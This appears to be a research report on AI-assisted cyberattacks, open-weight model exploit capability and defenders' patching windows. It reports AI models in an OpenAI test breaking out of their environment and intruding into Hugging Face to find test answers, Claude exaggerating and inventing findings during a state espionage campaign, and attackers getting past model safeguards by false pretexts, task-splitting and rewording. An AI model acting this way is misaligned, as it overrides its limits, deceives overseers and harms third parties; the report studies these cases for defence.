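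| How the intruder first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing (email only for Mandiant) | 16% | 6% |
| Stolen or abused credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Deceiving someone in conversation, usually by phone | 6% | 11% |
| Using access that another attacker had already gained | – | 10% |

Exploits are the most common way in, but in about two-thirds of the intrusions, attackers got their first foothold without one. That share includes intrusions that began in a way Verizon's main categories don't cover.

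Many of the exploits didn't involve memory corruption either. The three flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often were zero-days in business software that companies expose to the internet. The one in SAP's software let outsiders upload files without permission, and the one in Oracle's didn't check who was connecting. Finding such flaws takes skill, but using them doesn't require the long process of turning a crash into control, which is what makes V8 so difficult. Tests of V8 exploits therefore measure a skill that many successful intruders don't use.

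CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that Verizon's researchers attribute the rise in exploitation more to slow patching than to AI. Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. But both collections end months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so they don't cover what attackers have done with 2026 models.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for malicious hacking. Of these, 69% had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 6.5% had used it to move from machine to machine inside a network.

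That could mean that the models were poor at intrusions, or that the attackers already knew how to do them and wanted help with programming. The trend fits the first explanation a little better. In the second half of the year, as models improved, requests to develop tools became less common, and requests to explore a victim's accounts and extract data became more common. However, the study covers only people whom Anthropic caught using its own models, so it leaves out attackers who run open-weight models.

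Verizon found that AI-assisted malware mostly repeated known techniques. The typical technique already had 55 known examples, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example. Verizon's report includes some of Guru and colleagues' results, so it isn't independent confirmation.

### An espionage campaign run with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets and a handful of successful intrusions. Claude is a closed model, and the group had to get around its safeguards, which it did by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences and by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

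Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, mapping a target, finding a flaw in a web service, writing code to exploit it and using the access it gained. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People also decided whether to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

The group was limited by the lack of a model that could carry out an intrusion reliably by itself. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Exploit writing didn't limit the group, which relied mostly on freely available security tools. Anthropic saw little advanced exploit development.

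The group's own software made up for some of this by splitting the attack into tasks, tracking progress and combining results from many sessions. Guru and colleagues gave the group the highest possible risk score, even though it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Unlike those accounts, the group had software that let Claude chain the techniques together and act on the results.

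Anthropic banned the accounts, but nine months later the group probably wouldn't have needed Claude. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far on AISI's cyber ranges as Opus 4.5, which is newer than any Claude model the group could have used before Anthropic discovered the campaign. With the same software and the same people checking the results, the group could plausibly have run a similar campaign using GLM-5.2.

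### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, and they were looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both closed. In a later technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to the unreleased one, a research model it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

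The models reached the internet through a zero-day in a program that supplied software packages to the test environment. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. They used these to upload crafted data files that made Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets and later run the models' commands. In less than 13 hours, the models went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

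Memory corruption played only a minor part. The models found one bug that leaked a little of a server's memory, but exposed credentials and flaws in the handling of data files got them much further. In a separate incident on OpenAI's own network, agents gained full control of a machine by adapting a published exploit for a recent Linux kernel flaw. This was the N-day route, since other people had found the bug and written most of the exploit.

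No stage held these models back for long, so the case can't show directly which stage limits attackers. It does suggest that a weaker model would struggle to combine dozens of steps, each of which a good specialist could do. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the step that ran commands on a Hugging Face server, but the server blocked its attempts to get broader access. The research model found other ways to continue. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) similarly interprets the incident as a sign of models' growing skill at long, multistep operations, particularly without safeguards.

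The models also had advantages that an ordinary attacker might not. Many agents worked on related tasks at once and left each other notes, so a credential that one found became available to all. OpenAI paid for a great deal of computing. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, but only after the models had gained wide access.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released fixes for two memory-corruption flaws. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, which were presumably closed. It is unknown which models the attackers used, if any.

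Finding the bug was not the stage that limited attackers. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small group of maintainers had known about it for two years. Some attackers also knew early. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) reports that the security company's software blocked attempts from 17 internet addresses before the flaws became public.

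Attackers also had plenty of targets. *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow as experts downplay viability* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of more than 41 million vulnerable PHP services on October 22, compared with about one million running a fixed version.

Attackers lacked an exploit that worked on ordinary servers. Most public exploits succeeded only under laboratory conditions, because real servers load programs at unpredictable addresses. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts by October 22, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs, 2026) found that criminals who run networks of hijacked devices were among those trying.

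Specialists got past the mitigation within days. Greig reports that the security company VulnCheck had bypassed it by October 23 and called the work "far from trivial". SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes an unreleased exploit by another company, Trail of Bits, whose chief executive said the exploit worked on servers with normal settings.

By October 26, a researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which he had configured to make exploitation easier. Nobody had reported a mass attack. Two days later, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted about 209,000 attempts on the company's decoys but only two confirmed successes, both from the same address. Many of the attempts may have reached decoys that weren't vulnerable, so these counts can't be used to calculate a success rate.

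The same day, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network linked to the US government. Early reports like this need some caution. SC Media UK notes that the security company Palo Alto Networks had just withdrawn its claim that attackers used the flaws against a European government agency. But if Corvin's report is right, a capable group had a working exploit within a week, while botnet operators were still sending exploits that failed.

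The case is also weak evidence about open-weight models. GLM-5.3 had been available for at least a month when the flaws became public. If it could easily write reliable exploits for well-defended software, one might expect a working exploit to spread within days. None had by October 26, which fits the results on ExploitGym, where mitigations stopped most exploits. Still, five days is a short time, few attackers may have tried the model, and anyone with a working exploit had good reason to keep it quiet.

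### Whether attackers need new exploits

*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) argues that opportunistic attackers don't need zero-days because flaws that are years old still give them plenty of victims. Sanabria writes that criminals want easy money and avoid extra work unless forced to do it. As of September, he hadn't seen an increase in zero-day use.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, similarly argues that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, for example, an attacker would still have to set up a malicious website and get victims to visit it. Lambert had written earlier that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos, yet little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. After the wave of serious flaws in October, he mostly stood by his view but said he was nervous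 about it.

The reply is that what attackers need depends on what it costs. An exploit is expensive to write but cheap to reuse, so its cost per victim falls as the number of victims grows. If writing the exploit costs F, each attack costs c, and there are N victims, then:

cost per victim = F / N + c

Suppose an attack with a stolen password costs $120 per victim, including the password, while a new exploit costs $50,000 to write and then $20 per victim. The exploit is cheaper only if the attacker has more than 500 victims, since 50,000 / (120 − 20) = 500. If a model cuts the cost of writing the exploit to $5,000, that threshold falls to 50. These figures are invented, but they show how an attacker who has no use for new exploits today could want them next year. Cheaper intrusions alone wouldn't change the comparison much, because both methods require an intrusion.

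Real attackers do respond to how hard an exploit is to get. Mandiant found that at least four groups had probably exploited the SAP flaw as a zero-day. After SAP released a patch in April 2025, six more groups began exploiting the flaw. Attackers can often work out a flaw from its patch, which makes an N-day easier to exploit than a zero-day. The six later groups evidently had a use for the exploit once it became easier to get.

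Attackers also switch routes when an old one gets harder. Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026*, his summary of Mandiant's report, Kutscher (2026) attributes the decline to better automated defences and says that attackers moved to phone calls. Part of the drop may come from a change in how Mandiant classifies these cases. If companies now use AI to fix the old flaws that criminals rely on, new exploits should likewise become more attractive.

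The PHP case is the best evidence for the reply. CrowdSec saw 1,187 internet addresses try the flaws within five days. Botnet operators are the kind of opportunistic attackers who supposedly don't need new exploits. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher whom Greig interviewed, thinks several groups probably already have lists of vulnerable servers, ready for a working exploit. So there was plenty of demand, at least for an exploit that was free and worked on millions of machines.

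Sanabria's account therefore describes most current attacks well but is a poor guide to what happens if exploits become cheap. He partly accepts this, since he expects criminals to adopt AI quickly once it can do the whole job. Attackers will probably turn to exploits first for software that many organisations use, because one exploit then reaches enough victims to pay for itself. For a program that only a few dozen companies use, stolen passwords may stay cheaper than exploits for a long time.

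### Criminals, skilled groups and states

For ordinary criminals, the limiting stage is usually the intrusion, because they can buy or reuse what comes before it. Kutscher reports that 30% of the ransomware attacks Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with access that another attacker had gained, up from 15% a year earlier. The median time to hand over that access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first attacker now often installs the second one's software during the break-in.

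A model that could complete an intrusion from there would save criminals much of their remaining work. In Booz Allen's first round of tests, 17 of 18 models got into the network, but about half never moved on to a second machine. Sanabria notes that in a later round, GLM-5.2 occasionally reached the final objective. Together with AISI's results, this suggests that criminals can already use open-weight models against weakly defended companies, but that many attempts will fail. Exploit writing limits them mainly when they want to attack thousands of up-to-date servers at once, as with PHP.

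Skilled groups have people who can write exploits but can't match a government's staff or budget. Mandiant investigated a likely example, a suspected branch of the criminal group FIN11 that exploited Oracle's business software in August 2025, possibly using a zero-day, and stole documents. The victims received extortion demands in September. A group like this doesn't have to wait for a model that can write exploits, because its own experts can do that difficult work while a model finds the bugs and carries out the intrusions.

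For skilled groups, the limit is their experts' time. Triage therefore matters more to them than to other attackers, because a false alarm can waste days of an expert's work. An open-weight model that writes good exploits would let them attack more kinds of software, but it wouldn't give them a new ability.

States can usually carry out every stage themselves. The espionage campaign shows that they can also get useful work out of a closed model despite its safeguards, at least until the developer notices. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese state actors had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in another Asian country by mid-August 2026. How far open-weight models trail the public frontier probably matters least to attackers like these, who may also have access to unreleased models.

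States are limited by how many operations their people can supervise and how long they can stay hidden. According to Kutscher, intruders in espionage cases went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, compared with 14 days across all of Mandiant's cases. In one family of attacks on network devices, they stayed for nearly 400 days. A model that makes thousands of quick attempts could easily expose such an operation, and even GPT-6 Astra did poorly on Irregular's tests of evasion. For now, models are therefore more useful to states for attacking many targets at once, as in the campaign that used Claude, than for staying inside one important network for a year.

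## How much time the lag gives defenders

Suppose the company that makes the thumbnail program got Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic gave it to selected organisations. If an open-weight model that could exploit the caption bug came out five months later, the company still wouldn't have had five months to spare. It had to find the bug, confirm it, write a fix and get the shop to install it:

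spare time = (date attackers can act without safeguards − date defenders got access) − (time to find, confirm, fix and install)

If the result is negative, some users are still running the flawed program when attackers become able to exploit it.

### Counting from April 7

When attackers can act depends on their goal, because open-weight models reached the later stages of an attack at different times.

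| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days after April 7 | What attackers gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | July 27 (planned) | 111 | an occasional complete attack on a weakly defended network, but no ACE in V8 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 28 to September 17 | 143 to 163 | exploits for V8 about as often as Mythos Preview |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4 | 211 | some complete attacks on networks with antivirus software |

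July 27 is only the date Moonshot had planned, and any delay would have given defenders more time.

The maker of a well-defended program such as a browser probably has until day 143. Makers of easier targets may have had only 111 days, since K3 could already write exploits for some of them. GLM-5.3's safeguards didn't give defenders any more time, because Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

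April 7 is the right starting date for only a few organisations. Just Security, an online forum on security law and policy, counts 11 founding partners and 40 other organisations in Project Glasswing. Everyone else had to use weaker models or wait. Any customer could search source code with Claude Opus 5, which came out in July and finds bugs almost as well as Mythos 5. A company that started with Opus 5 had between 1 and 2.5 months before the GLM-5.3 weights came out.

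Defenders can also lose access to a model. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that US government restrictions in June cut organisations off from Mythos 5 for about two weeks, and that Anthropic could then restore access for roughly 100 vetted American organisations.

A rival closed model can end defenders' head start early if its safeguards are weak or attackers learn to get around them. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Mythos Preview. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 was much worse than Mythos Preview at developing exploits, so it didn't end the head start at that stage, but the next rival model may not be so far behind.

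### How long repairs take

Finding bugs is now the quick part of securing software. Within a month, most Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity.

Anthropic also reports that a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That figure is probably too low, because an average over finished patches leaves out the slow ones. By May 22, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious bugs Anthropic had reported to them.

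A finished fix still has to reach users. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) looked at 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine and found a median of 19 days between the fix and the Firefox release containing it. Its example of fast installation is Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, which typically takes seven days to offer an update to 90% of a company's enrolled devices and forces them to restart on day 11.

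For a fast software maker, the total might be 81 days: 30 to find a bug, 7 to confirm it, 14 to fix it, 19 to release the fix and 11 to install it. The 7 days for confirming are a guess, and the other numbers come from different products, so the total is only a rough estimate.

A slower project might follow the industry's usual disclosure timetable, in which the finder keeps a bug secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes first. If the project finishes its patch just before the 90 days run out and users take the full 45 days to install it, the fix takes 135 days after discovery, or 165 days including the 30 days to find the bug.

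| Software maker | Days needed | Spare days by K3 (day 111) | By GLM-5.3 (day 143) | By K3.1 Pro (day 211) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, with automatic updates | 81 | 30 | 62 | 130 |
| Slow, at the limit of the usual timetable | 165 | −54 | −22 | 46 |

The fast maker finishes well before GLM-5.3's release, and the slow one finishes three weeks after it. Both calculations assume that somebody starts work on the bug as soon as a model finds it, but in open-source software that often doesn't happen.

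By May 22, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to a post on Openwall (2026), which hosts mailing lists about software security. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost none of the findings had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic had already written in its own update that the 90-day period had barely begun and that it expected many more patches soon.

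The 90 days for those 1,596 vulnerabilities ran out by August 20. When Garrity counted about two weeks later, Anthropic's public list contained 202 fixed findings, while its dashboard showed 421. Even if 421 is right and all of those fixes were for bugs reported by May 22, maintainers had fixed only about a quarter of the 1,596. Maintainers don't always announce fixes, so some may have gone unnoticed, but most of the reported bugs were probably still unfixed when attackers got GLM-5.3.

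Many more findings hadn't reached a maintainer. By November 2, reviewers had checked about a sixth of the suspected vulnerabilities on Anthropic's dashboard. At their average pace since April 7, checking the rest would take almost three years.

The backlog makes the danger look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic reviews the most serious findings first, and maintainers sometimes patch a bug before Anthropic reports it. Garrity found 18 such cases. An attacker also has to find an unfixed bug before using it, and different models often find different bugs, as they did in the Windows kernel comparison.

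The Glasswing partners did better with their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put out a release with more than five times as many patches as usual. So the lag seems to have been long enough for well-staffed companies that could fix their own software, but too short for many volunteer projects.

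### Defenders don't need an exploit

The programmer can fix the caption bug just by adding a check on the caption's length. Defenders have to find, triage and fix bugs, while an attacker using a new memory-corruption bug needs a finished exploit as well as the bug itself.

Defenders gain if open-weight models become good at finding bugs before they become good at exploiting them, because anyone can then use a model to find and fix bugs that attackers with the same model can't yet exploit. According to AsiaOne, Moonshot made a similar case for publishing weights, saying that open-weight models let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention.

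In August, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 on CyberGym but trailed it at writing exploits. Baptista and Chen report that Mythos 5 completed 247 exploit tasks in six hours, almost twice as many as GLM-5.3.

Relying on this has two problems, though. CyberGym gives the model a description of the bug, which a defender searching for unknown bugs doesn't have. In the Windows comparison, GLM-5.3 found only about a ninth as many bugs as GPT-6 Sol, so a company relying on it would have missed most of the bugs the best closed model could find.

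The interval was also short or nonexistent at the level of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 reached that level both on CyberGym and in V8 exploits, so defenders who waited for its weights got no extra time. Open-weight models still trailed Mythos 5 in exploit writing when GLM-5.3 came out, though Kimi K3.1 Pro may have caught up since.

### A patch is also a guide for attackers

Once the programmer publishes the length check, anyone can compare the old and new versions of the program and see which lines changed. The new check shows that the problem was overlong captions. An attacker then only has to exploit the bug on machines that don't have the fix yet, without having to find it first.

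Developing an exploit for a patched vulnerability used to take specialists days or weeks. Xiao and colleagues note that the 2017 WannaCry attack came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In a 2020 Mandiant study, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 N-days.

Xiao and colleagues measured how quickly models could turn a fix into an exploit. They gave each model Firefox fixes without their tests, and copies of the JavaScript engine from before and after each fix. Mythos Preview turned 14 of the 18 fixes into a crash and 8 into an exploit that ran its own code. The first exploit took just under an hour and was ready 18 days before users got the fixed version of Firefox.

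Mythos Preview also worked without source code. From 21 patches to the Windows kernel, it produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine, at about $2,000 each. It would have finished all eight before Autopatch delivered the update to any device. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited, but Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of them. Companies that postpone updates because of such ratings are taking more risk than they may realise.

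Those tests used a closed model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested the same idea with GLM-5.3 and the complete Firefox browser. The model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when each version came out. It compromised all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. A user only had to visit a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

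This greatly weakens the protection that the exploit lag provides. After a fix becomes public, a user's exposure is roughly:

time exposed = time until the fix is released and installed − time to build an exploit

With a gap of 19 days and an exploit that takes two days, Firefox users are exposed for at least 17 days. Mozilla now releases updates about once a week. If a fix waits the full week, users are still exposed for five days, plus however long they take to restart the browser.

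The Firefox result doesn't mean that attackers can cheaply turn any patch into an attack. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic practice environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also depended on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed on October 27. The same approach failed against Chrome after they spent roughly another $100,000. No public evidence shows how many criminals are turning patches into attacks this way.

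Attacks do seem to be starting sooner, however. The security company Rapid7 found that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its appearance on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 to 5 days in a year, according to FOSSA, which sells software for managing open-source code. The figure covers only vulnerabilities that were exploited, and a vulnerability may join the list some time after the first attack.

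Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them, move fixes from test versions to the main release faster, and avoid publishing fixes together if an attacker could combine the bugs. This is harder for open-source projects, which usually work in public. The Windows results show that keeping the source private doesn't solve the problem either, though nobody has published a similar test with an open-weight model.

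Faster updates can't help everyone, because industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance schedules or can't stop running for an update. A patch can put these systems at greater risk for months, because it reveals the bug long before their owners can install the fix. Xiao and colleagues argue that a more lasting solution is to have fewer bugs to patch, for example by rewriting critical components in languages that prevent memory corruption.

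### Who gains from each delay

A long lag in exploit writing mainly helps software makers, because it gives them time to find bugs with a closed model and fix them before attackers can exploit them. Users benefit too, but only if they install the fixes before somebody uses the patches to work out what the bugs were. After that, a company that updates every three months may be worse off than if the maker had never found the bug.

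A long lag in intrusion helps organisations that run networks. The shop can't fix the thumbnail program and may not know which library it uses, but it can remove passwords from the server, require a second form of identification at login, and block the server from reaching the backup machine. Anthropic recommends similar measures because they don't depend on any single patch arriving in time. They also help when the attacker starts with a stolen password.

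How much of that time is left depends on the network. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on AISI's ranges mean organisations with only basic protection shouldn't count on any remaining lag, though no open-weight model has completed Zero Energy. Open-weight models are still unreliable on long attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

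A network operator can use the intrusion lag to put these protections in place even without access to the newest closed model, since most of them are old and well understood. Their main drawbacks are the staff time they take and the inconvenience they cause.

### What to do with a short head start

In July, AISI concluded that the lag gave defenders a short window to prepare before attackers might get today's best capabilities without the same safeguards. It repeated the UK government's advice to invest in basic security and AI-assisted defence. The calculation above supports calling the window short. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is about 122 to 213 days. A fast software maker that got access on the first day would finish 41 to 132 days early, while a slow one would finish anywhere from 43 days late to 48 days early.

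In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that stopping bad actors from getting dangerous models was an unwinnable battle. He wrote that governments should prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and that they should tighten security instead of restricting models.

Uren's best example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He told the models that he had permission to test the companies' security. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. When a model flagged a request, he reworded it and carried on. Uren thinks an open-weight model that runs locally could now do the same work. *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* similarly argues that most of the criminal economy isn't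 held back by any single task, and that a private model that helps with many tasks could change it deeply.

Uren is probably right about ordinary hacking, but it was too early to say "moot" about exploit writing. The open-weight model he relied on, Kimi K2.5, was worse than the closed models of its time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The first open-weight model known to exploit V8 as often as Mythos Preview was GLM-5.3, which came at least two months after he wrote. Software makers fixed real bugs in that time. His advice to improve security still holds, because restrictions on closed models only delay attackers, and the delay helps only if defenders use it.

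Lambert went further than Uren. In a post some weeks before PHP2Shell, he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in risk. He was responding to people such as the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said it would be a disaster if criminals got the model. Lambert's evidence was the lack of visible damage since GLM-5.3's release.

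A quiet September doesn't show that April would have been quiet too, because Glasswing partners had been repairing their software for almost five months by the time attackers got GLM-5.3. If Anthropic had published the weights on April 7, the partners would have had no head start, and attackers could have looked for the same ten thousand serious bugs that the partners found in the first six weeks.

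But Lambert has a point about the backlog. Maintainers had fixed only a minority of the open-source bugs Anthropic had reported, yet there was no public sign of widespread disaster after GLM-5.3 came out. This suggests that a capable model alone is not enough to cause one. Lambert has since conceded that "fine" was too mild a word for anyone who hadn't expected a period of turbulence. He now thinks software companies face an expensive change in how they work.

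Moonshot's rule against releasing open-weight models that extend the frontier of hacking ability is a useful minimum. If every open-weight developer followed it, attackers would never get a new capability from an open-weight model before at least one closed model had it.

But the rule doesn't guarantee defenders any time, because it would allow an open-weight model to come out the day after a closed model of the same ability. It is also unclear which models count. If a restricted model like Mythos Preview does, a developer could release an open-weight model that matches it while most defenders still had no access to anything as good. A fixed minimum delay would protect defenders better, but a developer would have to accept publishing a model that competitors had overtaken.

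Z.ai tried a version of this with GLM-5.3. Axios reports that the company first gave the model only to selected security partners in controlled environments. This let the partners start looking for bugs before attackers had the weights. But the evaluation lasted two weeks, about as long as Anthropic's average time for writing a patch, which left no time to find the bugs or to release and install the fixes.
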